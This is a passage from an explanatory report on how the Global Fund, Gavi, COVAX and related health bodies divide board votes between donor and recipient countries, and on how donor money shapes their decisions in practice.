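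The board sometimes skips the vote and treats a motion as approved unless enough members object. Four objectors in either group are normally enough to stop a motion. This procedure makes it easier to refuse funding than to commit it, because the by-laws require four objectors in each group to stop a refusal. Even if all ten implementers objected, the refusal would stand unless four members of the donor group joined them.

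The protection for each group is also weaker when the board chooses the executive director, who runs the Fund. The Global Fund (2026) set out the procedure before its latest search. The preferred candidate first needs the usual two thirds of each group. If that fails, the threshold falls to two thirds of the whole board with a simple majority in each group, then to two thirds of the whole board regardless of group, and finally to more than half of the board. On a board of 20, the last step takes 11 votes, so ten donors and one implementer could appoint someone whom the other nine implementers opposed. Ten implementers and one donor could likewise overrule the other nine donors. The ballots are secret, which protects members from pressure by large donors but also prevents constituencies from checking how their member voted.

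Between meetings the chair and vice-chair can take urgent decisions together, and the chair decides if they disagree. The two posts alternate between the groups every three years. Since October 2026 the chair has been Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway. The vice-chair is Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who worked for years in the constituencies for affected communities and for Latin America. So the donor side has the final say in a disagreement for now, although both officers are supposed to act in a personal capacity.

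### Gavi, the Pandemic Fund, Unitaid and UNAIDS

The vaccine alliance Gavi and three other health bodies have divided their board seats differently. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in 2022 and awarded its first grants in 2023 to help poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. Unitaid works to bring new medicines and tests to poorer countries. The table shows each board's basic layout. Boards adjust their membership every few years, so some numbers may have changed by late 2026.

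| Body | Recipient governments | Donor governments | Civil society and affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 7 of 20 votes | 8 votes | 3 votes |
| Gavi | 5 of 27 votes | 5 votes | 1 vote |
| Pandemic Fund | 9 of 21 votes | 9 votes | 2 votes |
| Unitaid | A seat for Africa and a seat for Asia, beside the founders Brazil and Chile | France, the United Kingdom, Norway and others | 2 votes |
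| UNAIDS | 22 governments elected by region, 5 of them African, with no separate donor group | Included in the 22 | 5 delegates without a vote |

The voting rule can matter as much as the number of seats. Gavi gives donor and recipient governments the same number of seats, but most of its other votes belong to independent experts, United Nations agencies, the World Bank, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation. If a board of 27 decides by two thirds of all members together, blocking a decision takes ten votes, and Gavi's five recipient governments have only half of that. At the Global Fund, where separate groups vote, four of the seven recipient governments could block a decision. On the Pandemic Fund's board, two-thirds voting by all members together would let eight of the 21 voters block a decision, so the nine recipient governments would have a veto without separate groups.

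Unitaid, like the Global Fund, lets each group decide how to select its representative. Its board members choose the chair, and affected communities have their own vote there too. UNAIDS was unusual among United Nations bodies in seating NGOs on its governing board, and people living with HIV have often filled those seats. The NGO representatives can speak in debates but cannot vote.

*Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance* (Gómez and Atun, 2013) examines why the Global Fund and Gavi gave civil society board seats while the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank did not. Gómez and Atun attribute the difference to who founded each institution. States alone created the banks, whereas campaigners, foundations and companies helped create the health funds, and early arrangements tend to last. The explanation is plausible, but they chose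 the four cases expecting this difference, so their study illustrates the idea without really testing it.

### A twenty-fourth of a vote

When countries share a board seat, each has only a fraction of a vote. Ooms and Hammonds calculated that, if each shared vote is split equally, the United States had 5% of all the Global Fund's votes in 2016, Burundi 0.25% and Nigeria 0.23%. Together, about 20 high-income countries had as many votes as some 170 low- and middle-income ones. The two African constituencies, which include Burundi and Nigeria, have since grown from 20 and 22 countries to 22 and 24, so the same calculation now gives Burundi about 0.23% and Nigeria about 0.21%.

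These fractions are averages. In practice, one member casts the whole vote for its group of countries. Nigeria's health minister currently holds the West and Central African seat and votes for all 24 countries there until the term ends. The Maldives, with about half a million people, does the same for a region that includes India. The other countries' influence depends on how well the member consults them, which is why the procedural rules above are so important.

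The Global Fund is still more evenly balanced than most of its peers. Shipton (2025), in *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance*, recorded who held board seats at 73 health partnerships in mid-2024, leaving out observers and the partnerships' own staff. From 265 candidates, Shipton included those that were active, worked across several countries, had health as an explicit goal and had at least one public and one private member on their governing body.

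The 73 boards had 1,001 seats. Governments of high-income countries held 170 and all other governments held 116, of which low-income countries held 18. High-income countries have roughly a sixth of the world's people but held 59% of the government seats.

Counting companies, universities, charities and foundations as well, Shipton found that people from high-income countries held 69% of the 811 seats sorted by national income. The other 190 seats belonged to international organisations, industry associations and other partnerships, which have no single home country. People from high-income countries held about 56% of all 1,001 seats.

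The Gates Foundation sat on 19 boards, one fewer than the United States government, while Malawi's government sat on one. Companies from low-income countries had no seats. Groups made up of affected people, such as those living with HIV, held 19 seats, or about 2%. Fourteen of those seats went to groups from low- and middle-income countries, making this the only kind of private member without a majority from high-income countries. NGOs that speak on behalf of affected people are far more common on boards. Civil society organisations held 114 seats, 80 of them from high-income countries.

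Shipton concludes that poorer countries appear to have lost influence as power moved from WHO, where each country has a vote, to partnerships like these. A seat count alone can't establish that. It gives a small nutrition partnership the same weight as the Global Fund, which spends billions of dollars, and it covers only a single moment. Shipton also acknowledges that a seat does not guarantee influence and that large donors sway WHO too. The count is good evidence of who sits on these boards, and recipients are a minority on most of them.

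### Africa's claim to a third seat

Sub-Saharan Africa's governments have asked for at least one more seat on the Global Fund's board, in addition to their current two. Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues made the case for this in *It is time to increase Africa’s governmental representation on the governing board* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2025). The countries in the two African constituencies accounted for 71% of the Fund's allocations in 2023, but have 10% of the votes. They also account for 95% of the world's malaria deaths, 60% of its HIV deaths and 33% of its tuberculosis deaths.

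The number of seats this justifies for Africa depends on the measure. If the seven developing-country seats were allocated in proportion to funding, Africa would have five. Allocating them by HIV deaths would give it four, and by malaria deaths six or seven. Its present two seats are about right by tuberculosis deaths. Asking for a third seat is modest by most of these measures, but the Fund does not adjust any region's seats according to any of them.

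The second argument is that two board members cannot speak for so many different countries. The African Constituencies compare South Africa and South Sudan, which share a seat. When the board discusses how the Fund should use its buying power to influence the market for medicines, South Africa wants help to make more of its own medicines, but South Sudan has hardly any drug industry. Only United Nations agencies had managed South Sudan's main grants, and its priority was to build systems sound enough for the Fund to trust a local body with the money. One member has to present both countries' positions on this and every other subject. The constituencies count 46 countries, or 23 per seat, and a third seat would cut that to about 15. Nalugala and colleagues count 47 countries.

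They also argue that the change would make the Fund's grants work better, but this part of their case is weaker. The research they cite is mostly about national ownership, meaning that governments lead their own health programmes and help pay for them. National ownership may well improve results, but that does not show that another seat on the Fund's board would increase it in recipient countries.

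Critics reply that African governments should make better use of the seats they already have. Some would rather strengthen the African Constituency Bureau, which supplies the two members with research and advice. They have a fair point about preparation, since a third member without good staff would be as poorly briefed as the first two. But the Fund could both strengthen the bureau and add the seat, as Nalugala and colleagues point out.

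Others say that Africans already speak through the NGO and community seats, or through the Eastern Mediterranean seat, which covers North Africa. In December 2026, a Tunisian doctor held the Eastern Mediterranean seat, and the holder of the community seat worked in South Africa. The African Constituencies respond that charities cannot speak for governments, which make the laws and run the health services. They add that North Africa's epidemics differ from those further south, and that countries in the Middle East can hardly represent Africa. Both replies are reasonable, but they support a seat for governments rather than for Africans in general.

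Donors and civil society groups have also worried that an eleventh implementer would upset the board's balance. On ordinary motions, the implementers still could not outvote the donors, because the donor group votes separately and four of its members could block a motion. The exception is the choice of executive director. If the search reached its last stage, eleven votes would be a majority on a board of 21, so the implementers could appoint someone without any donor's support. The board could prevent this by changing one procedure.

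A third seat would change more within the implementer group. With 11 members present, eight would have to agree to pass a motion, and four could still block it. The African governments would need one ally to block a motion instead of the two they need now. Other regions and the NGOs would have a slightly smaller share of the group's votes, which may help explain why support from fellow implementers has been lukewarm.

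Nalugala and colleagues suspect a financial motive as well. Only 57% of the money allocated to Africa for 2023 to 2025 went through governments' own financial systems. Much of the rest goes through international NGOs and agencies, which might lose out if power shifted towards ministries. This conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't prove that anyone hesitated because of it, and the article is a commentary arguing for the seat.

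African representatives first raised the idea in 2014. Other members asked for a clearer case and more evidence, and the discussion soon ended. The African representatives tried again between October 2023 and July 2024, in talks outside formal board meetings, and got the same response. Some members also didn't want to reopen the board's structure just before a replenishment, the round in which donors pledge money for the next three years. The proposal never reached the board's agenda. The 2025 article and a longer report coordinated by a programme at Wits University (2025) in Johannesburg were written partly to supply the missing evidence.

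The board has enlarged itself before, when an amendment in the Global Fund's *Board Decisions* raised the number of donor governments' seats from seven to eight. Adding an African seat would take another change to the by-laws. If consensus failed and everyone attended, the change would need seven votes from the implementers and seven from the donor group. The seven developing-country members could supply the implementer votes on their own, but four members of the donor group could block the change. In July 2026, the two African members represented all 46 countries at the board's 55th meeting, according to the African Constituencies' *Africa’s voice at the 55th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026). In December, sub-Saharan Africa's governments still had two seats.

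## Do recipient votes count when donors supply the money?

Recipient countries have enough votes to block a decision at the Global Fund, but the board cannot force donors to contribute. In February 2026 the board, including its African members, unanimously approved a financial plan that left less money for country grants than before. Rejecting the plan would not have raised more money. Similar voting seats at an AI company could have the same limit if the people supplying the money were free to supply less.

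Funders can get their way without outvoting anyone. They can pledge less, attach conditions, threaten to leave, send better-prepared people, settle matters before the meeting or win over the staff. The evidence for private pressure is weaker because it comes from interviews, since such pressure mostly doesn't leave a public record as pledges and conditions do.

### Pledging rounds

The Global Fund cannot borrow to pay for grants, so what donors pledge every three years limits what the board can do. The board adopted its current strategy in 2021 and costed it at $18 billion. Donors then pledged $15.7 billion. Morrow Sodali's *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024), a review by a consultancy the Fund hired, found that the board had not set priorities to match the smaller sum. One interviewee complained that the board asked managers to prioritise 20 different things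 for 20 constituencies. Recipients had a full vote on the strategy, but the pledges and the staff's choices determined how much of it was carried out.

The next round fell further short of the Fund's estimated need, which was again $18 billion. By July 2026 the Fund had $12.68 billion, about a fifth less than in the previous round. It has also begun telling countries when its support will end. The Developing Country NGO Delegation, which represents charities from recipient countries on the board, gives the numbers in *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). Sixty-one national programmes in 35 countries, each against one of the three diseases, will receive their last grants in the current cycle. Another 21, in 12 countries, should follow by the end of the next one.

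A pledge also doesn't guarantee that the money will arrive. In May 2025, after funding became uncertain, the Fund started cutting $1.4 billion from country budgets partway through a grant cycle. Its inspector general later visited five countries and was comfortable with how the Fund had managed the cuts, although the deadlines frustrated officials there.

Recipients have little recourse when this happens. *Challenges in international health financing and implications for the new pandemic fund* (Brown, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature on health funds and found that accountability runs mostly from recipients to funders. Recipients report on how they spent the money, but funders rarely have to report in the same way, and recipients often cannot hold them to a commitment.

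### Earmarks and the Gates Foundation

Earmarked funding is money that must be spent on a purpose the donor names. It lets a donor set a priority before the board discusses it. Brown and colleagues link this to what some scholars call "trojan multilateralism", in which a donor uses an international fund to pursue its own priorities.

In the Global Fund's budget for its current cycle, for example, money for country grants fell by 9.3%, while earmarked and "catalytic" money rose by 29.7% (*54th Board Meeting*, 2026). Catalytic money pays for projects that the Fund plans centrally, such as introducing a new drug in many countries at once. The two percentages have different starting points, and the one for country grants is measured from the level after the 2025 cuts. Country grants fell by nearly a fifth from their level before those cuts.

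The board put $260 million of the Fund's general money into catalytic projects. Private donors added $306 million, more than half of the total. Some board members warned that conditions on private gifts could limit flexibility and shift spending towards these central projects. They could do little about it, because turning down a gift meant for one purpose does not make the money available for another.

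Earmarks sometimes help people whose governments neglect them. In 2017 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda received money from the Fund, on top of their ordinary grants, to remove human rights barriers to HIV care. A government that treats some of the people most at risk of HIV as criminals might never have chosen to spend money on this. Letting recipient governments allocate every dollar would give them more power, but it could leave some patients worse off.

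The Gates Foundation both funds these bodies and helps govern them. It pledged $912 million to the Global Fund in September 2025, and one of its directors holds the board seat for private foundations. *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (Witter, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the foundation's influence to both roles. *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* (Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée, 2018) examined 18 boards and found that the foundation held seats on nine, more than WHO or the World Bank.

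Donor governments combine the same two roles, but they answer to parliaments and voters, while the foundation answers to its own trustees. A patient in Malawi has no vote in a donor country's elections, however. The foundation also gives money to WHO and many charities, so some of the people who might disagree with it at a board meeting depend on its grants. This matters much more than its one vote out of 20 at the Global Fund.

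### Staff, corridors and the fear of losing aid

Witter and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on less formal pressure. They analysed 271 documents and the views of 335 participants in 66 countries, gathered through interviews, meetings and a survey between February and July 2023. Participants included officials, campaigners, donors and employees of the funds. The office running a reform process drew up the first list of people to approach, so critics may be over-represented. The study also records insiders' beliefs about power rather than measuring it.

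These insiders considered funders the most powerful group because only funders could withdraw the money. They doubted that a board seat gave recipients much say. Boards typically met twice a year, members changed often, and the permanent staff knew far more than the members did. Some recipients sent government ministers, but their seniority was little help against mid-level donor officials who knew the board papers better.

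Donors and implementers differ most visibly in how well they can prepare for meetings. Morrow Sodali found that some donors had whole teams to read the board papers, summarise them and draft statements, while many implementer members also had another job. The Fund pays for a coordinator in each implementer constituency, and the African members have their own research bureau, but these constituencies also have more work to do. Papers are due three weeks before a meeting. One interviewee said that 600 pages was unmanageable for a group of ten countries that had to translate the papers and gather comments. Members who have seen only a summary can do little more than support or oppose a proposal as a whole, because suggesting a change to a particular clause requires someone to have studied the full text.

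Much of the persuading happens outside board meetings. Donor officials and the funds' staff run into each other in Geneva and Washington, where few representatives of poorer countries are based. One participant told Witter and colleagues that board discussion was "all muted and it all becomes politics and corridor speak". Sub-Saharan Africa's request for a third seat was handled this way. Members also tend to read out statements that their constituencies agreed beforehand, which leaves little room for anyone to change their mind.

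Organised informal meetings, such as retreats, may help recipients. Morrow Sodali asked board members whether their retreats were productive, on a scale from −2 to 2. Implementers gave an average of 1.25 and donors 0.69. Retreats include everyone who is invited, even people who miss chance conversations because they are not in Geneva.

Board members from poorer countries may also worry about aid from outside the Fund, because the donor governments on the board often give their countries money directly. Many implementers told Morrow Sodali that they were careful about what they said in case it damaged those arrangements. A health minister negotiating with Washington over HIV drugs has a reason not to embarrass the American member, even if nobody has made a threat.

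The same review's survey results were more positive. On whether members felt comfortable challenging one another, implementers' answers averaged 0.50 and donors' averaged 0.08. About 71% of implementer members and 86% of donor members agreed that both sides took part in decisions in a balanced way. Only 40 people serve as board members or alternates, so a few different answers would change these figures noticeably. The Fund itself commissioned the review and commented on a draft.

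Still, the survey is a reason to doubt that recipients are too afraid to speak in meetings. The two sets of answers are compatible if implementers speak freely on most subjects but hold back on the few that could cost their country money, which may be the most important ones.

Donors can also influence the staff who write the proposals. Morrow Sodali's interviewees thought staff responded more readily to donors, who asked more detailed questions and needed to be kept satisfied so that they would keep paying. A participant from South-East Asia told Witter and colleagues how this affects countries, describing outside financial agents who had to approve every step of a programme, so that the people running it put more effort into satisfying officials in Geneva than into serving communities. Donors have good reason to guard against fraud, which the Fund's inspector general described as a growing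 risk in 2026. But the checks mainly protect the donors' money, and nobody checks as closely whether a delay has left a clinic without drugs.

### The vote that the United States lost

The largest donor can be outvoted. At the February 2026 meeting, the Fund's staff asked the board to approve the $260 million for catalytic projects. Some members asked whether countries would get more value from the money if it went into their own grants. The staff replied that they had limited the sum to protect country grants as far as possible, and that the projects would do things no country could do alone. The board's strategy committee supported the plan, and the board then approved it. The United States, the largest donor, cast the only vote against.

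No other donor joined the United States, so it fell far short of blocking the plan. The defeat led to no visible retaliation. Total pledges stood at $12.64 billion in February and were slightly higher in July. But the stakes were low, because $260 million is only about 2% of that total. The vote also doesn't show that recipients can defeat donors, since every other donor sided with the recipients.

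Recipients gain when donors disagree, because recipients' votes can then help decide which donor gets its way. Witter and colleagues found that donor governments coordinated poorly. Several European governments were more willing to pay for general health services, while the United States concentrated on particular diseases, especially HIV.

Recipients came closer to changing a decision in July 2026, when the staff proposed redesigning how the Fund evaluates its own work to make the process quicker and cheaper. Members from across the board worried that evaluations would become less independent. The Developing Country NGO Delegation objected that the plan largely ignored the independent panel that reviews countries' funding applications. The board made no decision and told the staff to revise the plan and discuss it with three committees before bringing it back.

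Charities from recipient countries therefore helped to stop a staff proposal, at least for a while. It is hard to say how much their objection mattered, because donors shared the general concern and the account comes from the charities' own delegation. A plan that donors wanted and implementers voted down would be a harder test of whether recipient votes count.

Such votes would be hard to find in the record even if implementers used their veto often. The staff have good reason to rewrite or drop a proposal once they learn that four members of either group will oppose it, so a successful veto may never be recorded. Meeting reports also tend to attribute objections to "some constituencies" without naming them.

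### Civil society and country committees

In late 2017, Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée read the public documents of 18 large health partnerships to see what the partnerships wanted from the charities and patient groups they claimed to value. Fifteen partnerships described these groups as running programmes, and ten expected them to help raise money. Only eight mentioned a role for them in global decisions, and five mentioned a role as a watchdog.

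The boards reflected these priorities. Charities and affected communities held an average of 10.3% of the seats, compared with 23.7% for companies. Only seven of the 274 board members represented patients or other affected people, and two of them were doctors who acted as patients' advocates. Seat counts don't measure influence, and a well-organised group may achieve a lot with one seat. But a charity that depends on a fund for grants has a reason to soften its criticism. Some grant recipients in the study by Witter and colleagues found it hard to voice criticisms for this reason.

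Some campaigners have more influence from outside. Witter and colleagues report that lobby groups in rich countries put effective pressure on their governments over how to spend health aid. Interviewees gave this as one reason HIV receives half of the Global Fund's budget, although one argued that the pattern of disease would justify more money for tuberculosis than for HIV. These groups may have saved a great many lives, but they also give voters in donor countries a way to influence the Fund that a tuberculosis patient in Pakistan doesn't have.

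People in recipient countries have a more direct route through the country coordinating mechanisms, the national committees that manage applications to the Global Fund and oversee its grants. *Partnership and Participation* (Shelley, Kamya and colleagues, 2020) examined who took part when the DRC and Uganda applied in 2017. The sums were $527 million for the DRC and $465 million for Uganda.

The researchers asked people who had worked on the applications to name up to ten others they had worked with, then mapped the connections. In the DRC, 40 of the 67 people they approached replied, giving a network of 152 people. In Uganda, 30 of 65 replied, giving a network of 118. Charities and other civil society groups made up 47% of the network in the DRC and 22% in Uganda. In each country, about two thirds of these groups' connections were with other kinds of organisation.

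Taking part did not always mean having influence. In Uganda, the best-connected people worked for the health ministry, the national committee and technical agencies, while many civil society members were at the edge of the network, possibly because one umbrella group spoke for them. In the DRC, civil society was among the best-connected groups in the joint tuberculosis and HIV application, but some of its members said that nobody took their contribution seriously and that they were there to satisfy a Global Fund requirement.

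Respondents in the two countries also disagreed about the results. In Uganda, 93% said that working together had made the grants more responsive to the country's needs, compared with 42% in the DRC. Shelley and colleagues suggest that the type of application may explain some of the difference. Uganda submitted full applications, whereas the DRC submitted shorter ones that largely continued its existing programmes, so people in the DRC went through a similar consultation with less left to decide.

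Many people did not reply, and a map of who worked with whom can't show whose ideas ended up in the application. The study is still more direct evidence than a count of board seats. It suggests that the Fund's rules can bring patients and charities into the process but can't by themselves make officials listen.

These committees have conflicts of interest too. In South Africa, the health department sits on the committee and the national AIDS council runs it, so both help oversee grants from which they receive money. Some people interviewed by Witter and colleagues saw this as a sign of local leadership.

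### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

A large donor can affect an organization's budget by leaving or threatening to leave, as the United States did with WHO. It left on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had been the largest contributor, and WHO's members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than first proposed. They could have outvoted the United States on any resolution, but that would not have replaced its money.

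The United States didn't need to win a vote on Gavi's vaccine policy to put pressure on Gavi to change it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told Gavi's pledging summit in June 2025 that his government would give no more money until Gavi had regained the public's trust on vaccine safety. The previous administration had promised about $1.6 billion over five years. Gavi raised a little over $9 billion at the summit, against a target of $11.9 billion.

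The United States made a smaller cut to its support for the Global Fund. It pledged $4.6 billion in November 2025, down from $6 billion in the previous round, and remained the largest donor.

People who defend donors' seats argue that the seats keep donors contributing, and that recipients are better off with half the votes on a board that has billions to spend than with full control of one that has no money. Donor governments have to justify foreign aid to their voters, which is easier if they help control how it is spent. A government with no say over a fund could spend the money through its own aid agency instead, where recipients have no vote. Some of the people Witter and colleagues interviewed made a similar case against radical reform, warning that funders might leave if the funds changed too much.

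The American withdrawals only partly support this argument. The United States left WHO, where donors have no special seats, and continued to pay the Global Fund, where it has a seat to itself. But it also refused to give new money to Gavi, where donor governments have as many seats as recipients. Its complaints about WHO and Gavi were mostly about Covid-19 and vaccines, so board seats may have had little to do with any of the three decisions. Donors' seats probably make some governments more willing to join a fund and harder to ignore once they have joined, but they do not oblige any government to stay.

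Budget cuts can also make it harder for recipients to use the votes they have. By July 2026 the Global Fund had to close a $130 million gap in its running costs, and board members were discussing how to make governance cheaper. Many warned against smaller delegations, or more work outside formal meetings, unless the Fund first checked how this would affect constituencies with few staff. If each delegation lost one person, a constituency of 22 countries might lose its only French speaker, while a donor could still rely on its team at home.

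The shortage of money also led the Global Fund and Gavi to consider working more closely together. A task force, helped by the consulting firm McKinsey, examined 12 areas where they might cooperate. The Global Fund reported in February 2026 that committees and board members from both organisations wanted to set aside large changes, such as a merger, in favour of practical steps. These included joint work on malaria and tuberculosis and better-aligned applications, so that a health ministry would not have to deal with each fund separately. One constituency wanted to protect the Global Fund's values, country committees and inclusive way of working.

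Recipients had reason to be careful about a merger between Gavi and the Global Fund, because someone would have had to choose whose voting rules the new board would use, and recipient governments have a much stronger position at the Global Fund than at Gavi. By July, community representatives were already complaining that the plans for cooperation gave them too small a role. The staff proposed bringing a decision to the board in October.

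That October the board also chose Mark Dybul, who had led the Fund before, as the next executive director. He once ran the US government's AIDS programme, so he knows the Fund's largest donor well. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, says the job requires him to balance transatlantic rivalries against countries' growing demands for sovereignty. In *Priorities for the Global Fund’s New Executive Director*, the Center for Global Development also expects the new director to face pressure to reconcile donors' demands with greater control by recipient countries.

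### The Lusaka Agenda and the Accra Reset

Recipient countries have looked for ways to gain more control without relying on board votes. The Lusaka Agenda, agreed in December 2023, calls for the big health funds to fit in with countries' own plans. Under its five proposed changes, the funds would strengthen primary health care, help countries move towards paying for their own services, work together to make health outcomes more equal, coordinate their operations better, and support research and manufacturing in poorer regions.

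The agenda came out of the same reform process that commissioned the research by Witter and colleagues. Its five changes include some of the researchers' recommendations but omit others, such as limiting the creation of new funds. When the researchers consulted the reform process's steering group, 13 of the 22 people at the meeting came from donor governments or foundations, and three came from recipient governments. The Lusaka Agenda is therefore more a compromise between funders and recipients than a statement of what recipients wanted, though this evidence doesn't prove that funders weakened it.

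The agenda's larger weakness is that it relies on goodwill. Countries complain that each fund has its own forms, audits and consultants, and a shared plan would save them a lot of work. But the funds compete for the same donors, and each wants results it can claim as its own. Witter and colleagues doubt that voluntary reforms will achieve much if they leave these incentives unchanged. The African Union has taken up some of the recommendations, and its members could put more pressure on the funds by jointly refusing separate plans.

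The Accra Reset goes further and would have countries depend less on the funds. John Mahama, the president of Ghana, hosted a summit on African health sovereignty in Accra in August 2025 and launched the initiative at the United Nations the following month. Under it, governments would set their own health priorities, pay for more of their own services and build up local industry. Earlier that year, Ghana had lifted a cap on how much of its health insurance levy went to health insurance.

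Relying less on aid deals with the source of donors' power more directly than another board seat would. South Africa gets less than 5% of its health spending from aid, and officials there told Witter and colleagues that this limited the funds' power over the government. A country in that position can turn down a grant whose terms it dislikes. South Africa is also a donor to the Global Fund and Gavi.

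The countries with the least influence will find this hardest to copy. In Senegal, donors paid for 22.7% of health spending in the latest national accounts, almost as much as the government, which paid for 25.7%. In seven countries in sub-Saharan Africa, Gavi and the Global Fund together supplied more money for health in 2020 than the government did, so even doubling the government's health budget would not have replaced their funding.

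## What happened when COVAX promised every country a share of vaccines?

COVAX, a scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly and dividing them among countries, promised a share to every country that joined. A health fund can usually buy what it needs once donors have paid, but in early 2021 money alone was not enough to secure vaccines, because rich countries had already ordered most of the supply. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but took until late 2023 to deliver nearly that many.

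Four organisations ran COVAX from April 2020, before any vaccine existed. Gavi did most of the buying, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) invested in vaccine research. WHO wrote the rules for dividing the doses, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, led delivery. By the end of 2020, 190 countries and territories had joined, according to Gavi's *COVID-19 vaccinations shift to regular immunisation as COVAX draws to a close* (2023).

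### Self-paying and subsidised countries

More than 90 of the richer members paid for their own doses and used COVAX as a kind of insurance. It backed many possible vaccines at once, so a government whose own choice failed in trials could still get one that worked. Another 92 lower-income countries received free doses through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. Donors eventually put more than $12 billion into the fund, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*.

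WHO planned to give every country enough vaccine for a fifth of its people before any country received more. That would roughly cover health workers, older people and those with serious illnesses. But equal shares would not have protected countries equally. Fewer than one in twenty people in Niger are over 65, compared with more than one in five in Italy, so the same share would have reached people of much lower priority in Niger than in Italy.

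COVAX's founders had considered allocating doses by need. *I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised* (Nunes, McKee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the design changed over the summer of 2020 to treat rich and poor countries differently, partly to persuade rich ones to join. Some interviewees thought rich countries would have refused the original terms, while others thought the scheme should have dropped them and concentrated on poor countries.

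### What went wrong in 2021

Many rich governments, including some that had joined COVAX, signed their own advance contracts with manufacturers rather than wait for the scheme. COVAX started with no cash reserves, which limited the contracts it could sign early on. By November 2020 it had raised $2 billion for vaccines, but other buyers were already ahead of it in the queue for doses.

COVAX then relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In April 2021, during a severe outbreak, India stopped the company from exporting vaccines. COVAX's contract with the company could not override the government's decision.

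The export halt also saved lives. *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths* (Cullinan, 2023) reports an estimate that the Serum Institute's vaccines averted 3.6 million deaths in India in 2021. India was one of the 92 subsidised countries, so the halt mostly moved doses from some lower-income people to others. Still, one government decided where to send vaccines that dozens of others had been counting on.

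| Date | COVAX doses |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Goal of 2 billion by the end of 2021 |
| July to September 2021 | First large deliveries |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion delivered |
| October 2023 | 1.97 billion delivered |

Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023) counts 1.76 billion doses for 87 subsidised countries. That leaves about 210 million for everyone else.

Countries also needed refrigerators, syringes and staff to use the vaccines, and the money for these came late. Gavi approved $775 million for delivery only in June 2021 (Gavi, 2021). RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which the four founding organisations commissioned, found that delivery funding was not available when the first doses arrived. By the end of 2021, countries had used only a small proportion of it.

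Rich countries often donated spare doses that were close to expiring. A health ministry official in Côte d'Ivoire told the evaluators that vaccines sometimes arrived with a month left before they expired. Indonesia sent doses like these mainly to areas near Jakarta, where they entered the country, because there was no time to get them to remote islands. Late donations therefore made access to vaccines more unequal between cities and rural areas, although they reduced inequality between countries.

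By 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries could use. It cut back its own orders but kept accepting donations, probably in part because of pressure from rich countries and Gavi's donors, according to RTI International. Demand had also fallen. One Kenyan researcher told Nunes and colleagues that by the time vaccines reached African countries, most people had already been exposed to the virus and some doubted that vaccination was still worthwhile.

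### Who made COVAX's decisions

Gavi's board had the final say over how COVAX bought and distributed vaccines. Nguyen (2020), who was running that part of the scheme at the time, described the other main groups in *COVAX Facility governance explained*.

| Body | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Gavi's board | Donor and recipient governments, United Nations agencies, companies, experts, civil society | Final decisions |
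| Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee | A committee that Gavi's board set up | Approved contracts with manufacturers |
| Shareholders Council | Self-paying countries | Advice |
| AMC Engagement Group | Subsidised countries, donors and other funders | Advice |
| Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group | Technical experts | Approved each division of doses among countries |

Recipient governments had as many votes on Gavi's board as donor governments. But Gavi had recruited its board members to oversee childhood vaccination in the poorest countries, and some of the 92 subsidised countries had never qualified for Gavi's help. RTI International found that countries unfamiliar with Gavi's procedures were at a disadvantage.

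Civil society had a permanent observer on each of the two advisory groups. Its strongest position was on a coordinating body for all of COVAX, where its representatives met the heads of Gavi, CEPI and WHO. That body helped resolve problems but did not approve contracts.

Recipient countries and charities entered this structure late. According to Nunes and colleagues, these groups began asking for a role in May 2020, and Gavi launched the fund for subsidised countries on 4 June. COVAX did not include them in its governance until October. The self-paying countries' council first met on 2 November, and Gavi expected the group for subsidised countries to meet later that month (*COVAX Facility convenes first meeting of COVAX Shareholders Council*, 2020). By then the main features of the scheme were settled.

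Gavi's *COVAX Facility structure and governance* gives a more favourable account, in which Gavi staff consulted low-income countries, civil society and at least 170 experts about the design. The two accounts are compatible, because Gavi could have asked for people's opinions in the summer without letting them take part in the decisions. One campaigner told Nunes and colleagues about offering to help at the start, asking several times for a draft, and receiving one weeks later that had already changed a great deal.

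The Transnational Institute's *COVAX* criticises the scheme for confining government representatives to advisory bodies. This did little harm to the self-paying governments, whose council was also advisory, because they could buy vaccines elsewhere. That alternative gave them power, much as South Africa's small reliance on aid lets it refuse a grant. Most subsidised countries had no comparable alternative in early 2021. The African Union supported a separate buying scheme, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, partly in response to their exclusion.

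With more votes, recipient countries might have got the delivery money sooner, set a minimum shelf life for donated doses or made Gavi tell them earlier what to expect, but they would not have increased the supply of vaccine in April 2021. According to RTI International, the organisations running COVAX at first treated countries mainly as recipients of aid and later involved them more in planning. COVAX's staff defended the early approach by saying they had to decide quickly.

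### Deaths averted and the missed target

COVAX supplied 74% of all COVID-19 vaccines in the poorest countries, and more than half in 52 of the 92 subsidised countries. By the time it closed in December 2023, 57% of people in the 92 countries had completed a first course of vaccination, compared with 67% worldwide. Coverage was much lower in low-income countries, where 36% of people received at least one dose, according to a summary of the evaluation by RTI International.

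Researchers at Imperial College London estimate that COVAX's doses averted 2.7 million deaths in the 92 subsidised countries by the end of 2022. They fitted a model of how the virus spread to reported COVID-19 deaths and to deaths from all causes above the normal level in 185 countries and territories. They then ran the model as if nobody had been vaccinated and counted the additional deaths. Gavi reports that vaccines from all sources averted 13.3 million deaths in those 92 countries, so COVAX's share was about a fifth.

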